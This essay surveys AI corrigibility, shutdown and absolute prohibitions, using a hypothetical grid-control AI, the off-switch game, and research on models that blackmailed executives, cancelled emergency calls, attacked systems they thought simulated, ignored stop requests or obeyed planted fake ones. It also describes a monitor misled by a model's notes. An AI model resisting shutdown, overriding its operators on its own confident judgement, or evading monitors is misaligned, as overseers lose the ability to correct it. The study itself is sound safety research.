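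Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks better training helped, because adding more safety exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32 per cent may overstate what it would do to real people.

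In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after writing, again correctly, that the setting was simulated. Mythos 5.1's rate was about a hundred times its 0.3 per cent in the other test, so neither figure is a good guide to how often it would act wrongly at work, in a situation that neither organisation designed.

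Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low, and cites the incidents as the reason. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is reviewing both sets of incidents.

### Models in simulated emergencies

Other experiments have higher stakes and give the model something that might seem to justify a terrible act. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model managed the company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon. In the main version, the model was told to advance American interests, and the executive wanted the company to take a different direction. The model also discovered that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs,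 and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

In a harsher version, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models tested cancelled the call in at least some runs. Some wrote that their assigned goal was so important that this was necessary. The researchers called the setup extremely contrived because it left the models almost no other way to protect the goal.

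The model also behaved worse when it thought the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

*Nuclear Deployed* (2025), by Xu and colleagues, tests something closer to a choice between a terrible act and a disaster. The researchers ran 14,400 simulations that put 12 models in charge of decisions in settings such as a military crisis, where a catastrophic step would serve the mission. Some models took that step without being urged to, and some deceived others about it or defied direct orders from their superiors. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent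 of the 21 games.

War games reward players for winning, and models may treat them as fiction, so these rates are weak evidence of what a model would do with real missiles. The experiments also don't test the hardest part of the grid case, which is telling a real emergency from a false one. Researchers could test this by giving a model sound evidence of a coming disaster in half of the runs and planted or faulty evidence in the other half, then comparing how often it takes the drastic step. If it did so equally often in both, its alarm would be no reason to act. The models that reported a company for releasing clean water did badly on an easy version of this test.

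### Checking a machine's claim of an emergency

Anthropic at first believed its models' explanations. In July 2026, relying on what the models had repeatedly written, it announced that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew this account and said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. An automated monitor that reads a model's working notes for signs of recklessness made the same error. In a test, it did not flag the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the notes that no real people were involved.

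The system at the power grid could mislead its operators in the same way. Suppose it asks for permission to cut off the district and explains that the hospital's generators are probably working again, because a repair was due last week. Its assigned task is to prevent blackouts, and cutting off the district would also accomplish that. Mythos 5 reasoned worst in this kind of situation. The error would also distort the calculation more than an inflated forecast would. The one-in-a-hundred threshold for making the cut assumes that the cut would cause 20 deaths. If the system has convinced itself that nobody would die, any chance of a blackout would be enough to justify the cut by that calculation.

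This evidence comes from security exercises, where the task is to attack systems, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how far it carries over to other work. Both investigations concern a model that played down the harm it was doing, and neither shows that models tend to invent emergencies. A model's warning can still be a good reason to check the sensors, since operators who dismissed every alarm would eventually dismiss a correct one.

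The investigations suggest some checks the operators can make. They can go to the raw readings before they read the system's argument, and they can ring the hospital about the generators. They can also do what Anthropic did and show the same readings to a fresh copy of the model that has no blackout to prevent, although a copy may repeat the original's mistakes. These checks take time, and the grid system allows them ten minutes. It also matters that they check before the system starts to act, because in XenoSpectrum's comparison of the two investigations, models that recognised the harm early attacked less often, but once they had begun they almost never stopped.

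## The off-switch model and the design of correctable AI

Operators who find a mistake in an AI system's reasoning can correct it only if the system lets them. Since about 2015, researchers have used small mathematical models to calculate when a machine would let people overrule it.

### Why a machine with a goal may resist shutdown

An agent that maximises expected value works out how good and how likely each option's possible results are, then picks the option with the highest weighted average. Such an agent can resist shutdown without fearing death. As *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the agent's goal is to fetch coffee, it will fetch less once somebody switches it off, so disabling the switch has a higher expected value than leaving it alone.

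The same reasoning applies to retraining. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that an agent has a reason to protect its present goal even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different one. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four criteria:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
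2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The paper then focuses on the shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses it, should not prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not press it itself or trick someone else into pressing it. Any new agents it builds should also obey the button, and unless the button is pressed, the agent should do its ordinary job. None of the paper's designs has been shown to meet all five conditions.

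The obvious design is to reward the agent for shutting down on request, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary work is worth 100 points and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can also give up 5 points to block the button or to make sure that someone presses it. If shutting down earns 40 points, leaving the button alone is worth 70 on average and blocking it is worth 95. If shutting down earns 160, leaving the button alone is worth 130 on average and getting someone to press it is worth 155. The agent might then misbehave to get the programmers to switch it off. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 90 and 110 points, and that range shrinks if manipulation takes fewer points.

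Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception would work, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks arguments like these prove less than people suppose. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and staying switched on can serve one goal while damaging the others. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. This is a fair objection to the claim that almost any capable agent will resist shutdown. It is less reassuring about the grid system from the opening example, whose reason to stay on is to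 save 2,000 people.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the machine a reason of its own to accept shutdown. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can tell the human what it proposes and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

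Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as long as the human judges correctly and the robot thinks the act could be good or bad, the robot does better by deferring, even if it is very confident that the act is good.

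But people make mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. Let *e* be the chance that the human decides wrongly. She then allows a good act with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*.

This falls below 7 once *e* is greater than 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Beyond that point the robot does better by ignoring her. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will put up with:

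| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the off-switch model, a robot that is certain of its judgement gains nothing by deferring to a human, even one who is never wrong. If it thinks there is any chance that the human will wrongly stop it, it should act without deferring.

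The stakes are much more lopsided for the grid system. Cutting off the hospital's district saves a net 1,980 lives if the forecast is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. With those figures in place of +10 and −20, a system that was only 50 per cent sure of the blackout would stop deferring if it estimated that its operators were wrong more than 1 time in 100. At 90 per cent, the limit is about 1 time in 900, and few people who work night shifts are that reliable.

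### Listening to people and then ignoring them

In the game, the human's answer decides what happens. The grid system, however, has already warned its operators and heard their doubts, and it can still carry out the cut. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a robot can value what people tell it without having any reason to let them decide. Suppose the grid system is 90 per cent sure of the blackout and its operators are right nine times in ten. Their refusal lowers its confidence to 50 per cent. The cut would still save 980 lives on average, so a system that only compared expected deaths would go ahead.

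Neth's own example is an assistant called Rob that is 90 per cent sure its owner, Alice, would like an expensive hotel. Rob estimates that the hotel's value to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always shows what she wants. But her answer could be misleading because the line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of this exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking. Not asking hardly matters with a hotel, but Neth also considers a machine whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange.

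Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask Alice when her answers are unreliable, provided his starting beliefs about her are sensible. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, and giving a machine the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

An AI that defers only because it is uncertain will therefore not defer in the case at issue here, where it is sure that it must act and thinks its overseers are mistaken. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent that treats its goal as settled learns nothing from human intervention and is only hindered by it. The reasons for self-distrust in the Petrov case might make such a system less sure, but only if it accepted them.

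Designers could try to keep the machine permanently unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, because it can no longer tell good proposals from bad ones, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has.

### When obedience costs something

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the opposite worry, that a robot may obey too much. In the paper's model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot uses her orders to estimate what she cares about. It can then follow the order or do what is best according to its estimate. Always obeying is ideal only if she never makes mistakes. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model of her eventually does better. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only those orders that were the best choice anyway.

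All of this assumes that the robot's model of her is correct. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some things she cared about obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a grid system might model the cost and length of a power cut but not which customers depend on machines to breathe. If its operators refused to cut off a hospital, it would attribute the refusal to human error. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more, which is the safer error.

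Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of human preferences is incomplete. With a complete model, it can nearly always find some set of preferences that would make a single order sensible. So the robot should obey at first, for the first ten orders in their simulations, and count the orders it can't explain this way. If there are many, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. They ultimately want robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but they would rather err on the side of obedience until the models are good enough.

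*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm can result when a robot's model of what people value contains an error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a machine learns people's goals by working with them. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot counts the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the human says, because it rates that path higher whatever the human wants. This loses 50 points in 5 per cent of all cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the best possible gain of 2.

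A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to follow it, since the same error leads it to ignore the command. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can order it to take the safe path and shut it down if it takes another, for an average of 0.9 points. But this works only if the robot can't take a route where the command can't reach it.

Carey also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' safeguard. Suppose a robot records two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. Its predictions of the human's orders will look perfect, so it will pass the test and may then take the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, such a robot would never shut down. Because an off switch should work even when the designers have got something else wrong, Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check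 thoroughly, that overrides everything else, and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

### Deference that does not depend on who is right

More recent work tries to make a machine defer whatever it believes. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
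3. telling the truth
4. avoiding effects that permanently close off other options
5. doing its task well

Nayebi weights the scores so that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. Suppose the task can add or subtract at most 100 points, while waiting earns 1,000 and acting without approval loses 1,000. A grid system built this way would wait even if it were certain that the blackout was coming and that its operators were wrong, because the 2,000 lives affect only the task score. Nayebi proves that in a single-step version of the game, the agent waits whatever it observes and however unreliable the human is.

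The proof needs a limit on the task score, because without one a large enough number of deaths would outweigh everything else. The limit also gives some protection against a manipulator who invents enormous stakes, since exaggerating beyond a certain point has no further effect on the score.

Training is the weaker part of the scheme because the system would have to learn to estimate each score from examples, and the guaranteed limit on how often it breaks the rules loosens as those estimates get worse. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever misbehave, though engineers can still check a limited number of steps.

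Another approach tries to remove the motive for resisting shutdown. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to control whether their shutdown button is pressed, even when this means sacrificing something else they value. He proposes training agents that have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent would prefer a good hour of work to a bad one but have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day.

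Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026 on simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, while choosing almost at random between a short game and a long one. He objects that this wastes a lot of potential, because the agent would still choose the short game half the time even if the longer one offered a thousand extra coins. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that such an agent can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The paper proposes modifying the agent's goal instead, so that the agent accepts updates to that goal. This meets four of the five shutdown conditions that Soares and colleagues set, and an extension deals with the fifth, about new agents.

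Indifference to shutdown would do little to protect the hospital, however, because an indifferent grid system could still cut the district's power in the first minute, before its operators could switch it off. Nayebi's agent does better here because it must wait for approval before acting.

Thorstad would probably find all this machinery excessive. He argues that a shutdown request is strong evidence that something is wrong, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes will want to comply simply because they asked. The first argument repeats the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it is much weaker when the AI believes it knows more than the person making the request. The second is more promising, because an agent can respect a request it thinks is mistaken. But if it weighs that respect against 2,000 deaths, it will presumably make the cut. To prevent this, the agent would have to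 put respect for the request first, as in Nayebi's ranking.

It is also unclear how to get a very capable system to accept limits it could overcome. Rost suggests that the system might come to endorse those limits through its own reasoning, because people's trust is useful to it. But it would then defer only as long as it kept reasoning that way, and an emergency is when it would be most likely to conclude that trust matters less than lives.

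### How current models respond when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested how seven current models responded to a request to stop, inserted into records of half-finished programming jobs. The models could check a digital signature to confirm the request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

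Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had almost used up its budget and ordered to stop, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most models that failed to stop carried on working without openly refusing.

Low rates like these are encouraging, but the worst a shutdown could do in these tests was leave a program unfinished. The tests don't show what a model would do if it believed that stopping would kill people. Some earlier failures were also easy to fix. Thorstad describes an experiment where three leading models avoided a shutdown script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models plainly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared.

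When Biyani and colleagues left out the signatures, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply with 23 per cent of the requests on one set of tasks, up from none. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had obeyed most of the genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones, and Fable 5 stopped for one. A model that can't tell who sent a request tends either to resist its operators or to obey strangers.

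### Serving bad principals

A signature shows who sent a command but not whether they should have sent it. An AI that always lets its principals stop and retrain it will do the same for principals with bad aims. Nayebi proves that an agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do more harm than good. His guarantee of a good result assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever its plan looks harmful. If the company that runs the grid wanted to cut off a district because the residents were on strike, requiring the company's approval would not protect them.

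Defenders of corrigibility reply that a corrigible system can still refuse orders, as the German pilots' association advised its members to do if told to shoot down an airliner. The ability to refuse matters because bad leaders have usually needed many people to carry out their orders, and a machine that never refused would remove that obstacle. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists restricting what an agent can do as a further safeguard, though there the aim is to protect human oversight. The weakness of the reply is that the company could retrain the system until it stopped refusing, which nobody can do to a pilot.

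They can also point out that the alternative is worse, because an AI that resists correction whenever it judges its principals to be bad will also resist good principals whom it has misjudged, as the models did when they tried to report a company for releasing clean water. Residents can take a bad company to court, but a court order is of little use against software that has locked everyone out. This argument is strong where courts and regulators work, but much weaker under a dictatorship.

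The objection seems stronger against retraining than against shutdown, because someone who can retrain an AI can eventually make it do almost anything. Someone who can only switch it off can do much less with it, although stopping software that keeps the power on could itself be an attack. A grid company could therefore let any operator on shift stop the system but require several signatures for retraining, including at least one from the regulator. That would help against a rogue manager, but not against a government that controlled both the company and the regulator.

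## The proposal to give AI prohibitions that no stakes override

A corrigible AI can still do terrible harm if its principals order it to, or if nobody stops it in time. An absolute constraint is meant to hold in both situations. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) recommends training such constraints into advanced systems. He leaves open whether absolutism is the correct moral theory, because he thinks an AI that refuses certain acts whatever the stakes would be safer either way.

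### What to conclude when an AI wants to kill millions

Suppose engineers discover that their AI wants to kill millions of innocent people. Either this is an extraordinary case in which they would want it to, or the AI is misaligned, meaning it wants something they don't. Barrington argues that misalignment was much more likely than such a case before the discovery, so it remains much more likely afterwards.

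He gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how the argument works. Say there is 1 chance in a million that we would want the killing, and 1 chance in 100 that the AI would wrongly favour it. Then

P(the AI is right | it wants to kill) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. This is slightly generous to the AI, since it assumes that the AI would always recognise a case where the killing was right.

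An AI that would kill a million people to save everyone else alive, about eight billion people, would need to be right more than 1 time in 8,000 to save lives on average. By that measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right is low enough to justify a ban. The break-even probability falls as the number of people who could be saved rises, but for a million deaths it can't fall much below 1 in 8,000 if only people alive today count. A consequentialist who also counts all future generations might want the AI to go ahead at far longer odds.

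The argument is much weaker for smaller wrongs. The designers of the grid system from the opening example can easily imagine a night when they would want it to cut off the hospital. Suppose they put the chance of such a night at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the system wrongly concludes it should make the cut at 1 in 100. The system would then be right about 1 time in 11 when it reaches that conclusion, and the cut saves lives on average even if it is right only 1 time in 100. So Barrington has a good argument for banning mass killing, but designers who want to ban the hospital cut need other reasons, such as the risk of forged sensor readings.

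The ban also needs careful wording. Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill might instead make people's lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

### How much risk of killing to allow

Almost anything a machine does has some small chance of killing someone. D'Alessandro points out that a ban on every act with any chance of serious harm would leave an AI unable to act. Designers could permit acts that are, say, 99.9 per cent safe, but any such threshold is arbitrary. A threshold also gives the AI no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

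Barrington's decision rule is an attempt to solve this. It ranks duties above all other considerations, and works in three steps:

1. For each possible act, the AI estimates how many violations of its duties to expect, such as the average number of people it would kill.
2. It rounds each estimate to the nearest multiple of some number, which depends on the context.
3. It picks the act with the fewest violations after rounding, and uses expected value to decide between ties.

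If expected killings are rounded to the nearest tenth, a drive to the supermarket with a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian counts as zero killings, so the driver may go if the groceries are worth the trip. An act with a one in a million chance of killing a billion people counts as 1,000 killings, and no benefit can justify it if a harmless option exists. A rule that ignored one-in-a-million chances would allow this act. Barrington had already argued in his 2022 thesis, *Deontological decision theory*, that ignoring even very remote possibilities makes it hard to decide rationally. When every option is deadly, his rule chooses the one with fewer expected killings, which answers part of D'Alessandro's objection.

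This still depends on an arbitrary figure, because somebody has to choose how coarsely to round. Rounding to the nearest tenth reduces a 4.9 per cent chance of killing one person to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify the action. A 5.1 per cent chance rounds up to a tenth, so the prohibition applies even if the action would save the whole human race.

Small risks also add up. An agent could divide an act that is certain to kill into many acts that each carry a slight risk, and Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has already taken some risk. That might work for a single machine, but copies of one system in a hundred cities would need to keep a shared total of the risks they take.

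For the hospital's patients, the bigger weakness is that the AI estimates the harm itself. If the grid system expects 20 deaths, it can't cut the power. But if it convinces itself that the backup generators have only a 1 in 500 chance of being out of service, the expected number of killings falls to 0.04, which rounds to zero, and it then decides on the basis of the 2,000 lives. Claude Mythos 5 reached similarly convenient conclusions about the people it attacked in the British tests.

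### Ronnie's revolver

Barrington's rule breaks a principle that many decision theorists accept. According to the sure-thing principle, if you ought to do something when a certain fact is true, and also when it is false, then you ought to do it when you don't know which. Barrington's example is Ronnie, who is pointing a revolver at Amber. It has 100 chambers and one bullet. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save anyone, and these are the possible results:

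| | Bullet in chamber 1 (1%) | Bullet in another chamber (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| He pulls the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a small fright |
| He doesn't | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew that the bullet was in chamber 1, he would have a duty not to pull the trigger. If he knew it was elsewhere, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. Either way, he should not pull it. But he doesn't know where the bullet is, and we are assuming that a 1 per cent risk of killing one person rounds to zero. Pulling the trigger might save many people, so the rule requires him to pull it.

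Barrington's explanation is that the risk is small enough to take, and the benefit still possible, only while Ronnie is uncertain. He replies to the charge that this is irrational by saying that the usual arguments show only that people who break such principles sometimes end up with a worse outcome than they could have had. An absolutist already accepts worse outcomes for the sake of duty, so he hasn't failed by his own standards.

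This is a good defence of someone who refuses to kill for a greater benefit, but it doesn't quite cover Ronnie. Suppose he can open the revolver and look. If he looks, he won't pull the trigger when he sees a bullet, so 1 time in 100 the other people will die. If he doesn't look, he can pull the trigger and save them. Both plans count as zero killings after rounding, so under the rule he should choose not to look, because that has the better expected result.

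In the same way, a grid system that thought the hospital's generators were probably working would have a reason not to call and check, because if it learned they weren't, it would be forbidden to cut the power. Designers could add a duty to check if they anticipated the problem.

### Training the constraint and using it for shutdown

Developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns to repeat what earns a reward. To train an absolutist system, they would have to reward it for acting rightly, even when another action would have turned out better. Barrington's example is a painkiller that cures headaches but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. An ordinary system learns not to prescribe the drug because it gets a penalty when patients die. An absolutist system gets a penalty every time it prescribes the drug, even when the patient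 recovers.

Barrington also suggests splitting the system in two. One part proposes whatever would earn the most reward, and the other vetoes proposals that carry too much risk of breaking a duty. Some researchers expect any sufficiently advanced AI to discard its duties and purely maximise expected value. He answers that with either kind of training, breaking a duty never earns the system more reward, so it has no reason to learn to do it. That seems right if the penalties and vetoes are accurate. But if the first part learns which proposals get vetoed, it could also learn to describe a dangerous one in a way that avoids a veto.

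Prohibitions could also make learning safer. A driverless car trained in a simulator may learn dangerous habits because the simulator never matches the real world exactly, and a prohibition gives some protection against them. Systems that keep learning after release have to try unfamiliar actions, and a prohibition could rule out the ones nobody wants them to try even once.

Barrington would apply the same approach to corrigibility by giving the AI one duty not to interfere with its shutdown button and another to shut down when someone presses it. These duties rank above any preference the AI has that nobody press the button, so designers don't have to set a reward for shutting down that exactly balances the reward for carrying on. Nayebi's ranked scores work in much the same way.

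Barrington admits that the AI would still have a motive to find loopholes in these duties, so the proposal works only if they are stated precisely and the AI is properly trained to follow them. Like indifference to shutdown, these duties would not protect the hospital unless the AI had a separate duty not to cut its power.

### Why a moral AI might not be a safe one

Barrington describes one way that giving an AI good moral judgement instead of prohibitions could go wrong. Future technology might create beings who turn resources into happiness much more efficiently than we do, so that the resources that now make a hundred people happy could make a million of these beings ten times happier. An AI that tried to maximise wellbeing would see good reason to replace us with them.

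Its designers could try to prevent this by training it to believe that humans are worth more. But Barrington thinks a capable learner might find evidence against a false belief, or draw strange conclusions from it. It might decide that humans are special because of their DNA and replace them with creatures that have human DNA and no feelings. An absolutist AI could believe that replacing us would be an improvement and still refuse to do it.

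D'Alessandro finds that a morality centred on avoiding harm, though it looks safer than one centred on maximising happiness, carries a similar danger. Many deontologists who aren't absolutists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Anyone who has a child helps to cause all the pain and pleasure in that child's life. Suppose a fairly good life contains 100 units of pleasure and 40 of pain, and that harm counts three times as much as benefit. The pain then counts as 120, which outweighs the pleasure, so having the child was wrong. Some philosophers conclude from arguments like this that it would be better if humanity died out.

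An AI that agreed with them wouldn't necessarily kill anyone, since most deontologists think each agent should avoid doing wrong but need not minimise everyone's wrongdoing. But D'Alessandro describes two ways it might still threaten us. If it expected people to use it to settle other galaxies and create enormous numbers of people, it might disable humanity first to avoid taking part. It might also try to persuade us to stop having children, which even an absolute ban on killing wouldn't prevent.

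This is far-fetched as a prediction. Most people who found that their moral theory favoured human extinction would take that as strong evidence against the theory. D'Alessandro makes the same point, but adds that we can't rely on an AI to react the same way. Current models learn from human writing and have probably absorbed some of that common sense, but relying on it would be rash.

D'Alessandro concludes that when a moral AI and a safe one come apart and the risk is catastrophic, we should choose the safe one. He gives four reasons:

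1. People can usually reverse a safety measure, but nobody can reverse extinction.
2. The morally best act may not be what we have most reason to do overall. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep a small part of the universe for humans even if filling all of it with pleasure were morally better.
3. There may be no moral truths for an AI to follow, and we would still have reasons to protect our own future.
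4. We may owe humanity a kind of loyalty. Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that things will never improve here until we are gone, and he thought we would be right to resist them.

These are good reasons to stop an AI from sacrificing humanity to a theory. They don't support an absolute ban on killing, because if killing 20 people were the only way to prevent extinction, all four would seem to favour doing it. D'Alessandro doesn't claim that they support such a ban. He says that an AI that killed five people to perfect a technology that would greatly improve human life would be unsafe by many standards, but that it doesn't immediately follow that nobody should build such an AI.

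### Setting a very high threshold instead

One compromise is to forbid killing unless an enormous number of lives is at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends this kind of threshold deontology and compares it to a dam, which holds back water until the water rises over the top. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes his view that Israeli interrogators will almost never, and perhaps never, face a danger large enough to justify torturing an innocent person. Below that threshold, Moore says, the ban works "as absolutely as absolutism". A machine that followed his view would almost always behave like Barrington's, but it could still break the ban to avert a large enough catastrophe.

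Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, argues in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) against adding thresholds to deontology. In one of his cases, which Cook discusses, police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs, and the police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Now only 99 are in danger, so the police have to stop. They have tortured her to save one person, which the rule was supposed to forbid.

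Cook replies that the police may continue, because the torture is a single process that will save all 100. But he accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after 50, the torture would never have been permissible. Neither the police nor a machine could have known at the start that he would stop.

Anthony Ellis's *Deontology and the Arbitrary* develops the familiar complaint that thresholds are arbitrary. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. You must refuse if they hold one hostage, but most deontologists who allow exceptions would permit the murder if they hold a plane with 400 people on board. On that view, the murder must become permissible at some number in between, and Ellis can find no reason for choosing one number over another.

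Calling the boundary vague doesn't help. There is no exact point where red becomes orange, but people agree that some shades are definitely red, so we know roughly where the change happens. Ellis thinks we have no such knowledge about how many lives saved would justify a murder, and that putting the threshold somewhere between 50 and 60 is as arbitrary as putting it at 57.

Moore answers the charge in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018). On his account, the more stringent obligation prevails both below and above the threshold. Usually the obligation not to kill is more stringent, but if the disaster is bad enough, the obligation to prevent it is. The exception then follows from the same comparison that explains ordinary cases, rather than being added to save the theory. This gives a reason to expect a threshold to exist, but a designer also has to know where it is.

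Ellis's solution is more useful to a designer. He suggests treating moral requirements like laws. A speed limit is meant to reduce the risk to life, and that purpose gives a sensible range within which lawmakers can pick any number. A company that sets a threshold for its software is also making a policy, and it can defend an arbitrary number as a parliament defends a voting age of 18. Cook would instead survey people's moral intuitions and use the average answers, while Alexander says that even if almost everyone agreed on 56, he would want to know why.

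So arbitrariness troubles the designer less than the philosopher, and the designer's greater problem is that an AI has to judge for itself when the danger has passed the threshold. In *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), Moore observes that terrorists may sincerely but mistakenly believe their killings do more good than harm, and that the legal defence of necessity doesn't protect people who make this mistake. A court can find out afterwards that they were wrong, but an AI has only its own belief to rely on when it decides whether to act.

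The designer must also decide how a threshold of a million lives applies when the danger is uncertain. If a 1 per cent chance of 100 million deaths is enough, the ban is open to Pascal's mugging, in which someone claims stakes so large that even a tiny chance of them meets the threshold. If the AI must be nearly certain of a million deaths, few real emergencies will qualify, because evidence for an unprecedented disaster is rarely that strong. A careful forger could still fabricate enough evidence to make the AI nearly certain.

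Raising the threshold also means that a smaller share of apparent emergencies will be real. Suppose that, across all the systems in use, a real emergency with 1,000 lives at stake arises once a year and one with a million arises once a century. If people plant ten false emergencies a year at either threshold, the share that are genuine falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 1,001 as the threshold rises from 1,000 to a million. The exception might still save lives on balance, since at the higher threshold it would save an average of 10,000 people a year and kill 200 if each false alarm killed 20. It would do more harm than good if each false alarm killed more than about 1,000 people, or if forgers learned that the trick worked and tried it often enough. Designers would have to estimate these numbers before seeing any real cases.

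### The emergency in which the machine refuses

The drawback of an absolute constraint is easiest to see in a hypothetical case where the AI is right. An AI controls the doors and ventilation of a laboratory where an engineered virus has just escaped from its container. The only way to keep the virus inside is to seal one wing and fill it with a sterilising gas, which will kill the three people working there. Otherwise the virus will spread and kill several hundred million people, including those three. The AI has worked this out correctly and called everyone it can reach, but nobody has answered. Its constraint prevents it from gassing the wing, so the virus spreads and hundreds of millions die.

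The refusal helps nobody, because the three people the ban was meant to protect also die. The designers knew something like this could happen when they chose a rule without exceptions.

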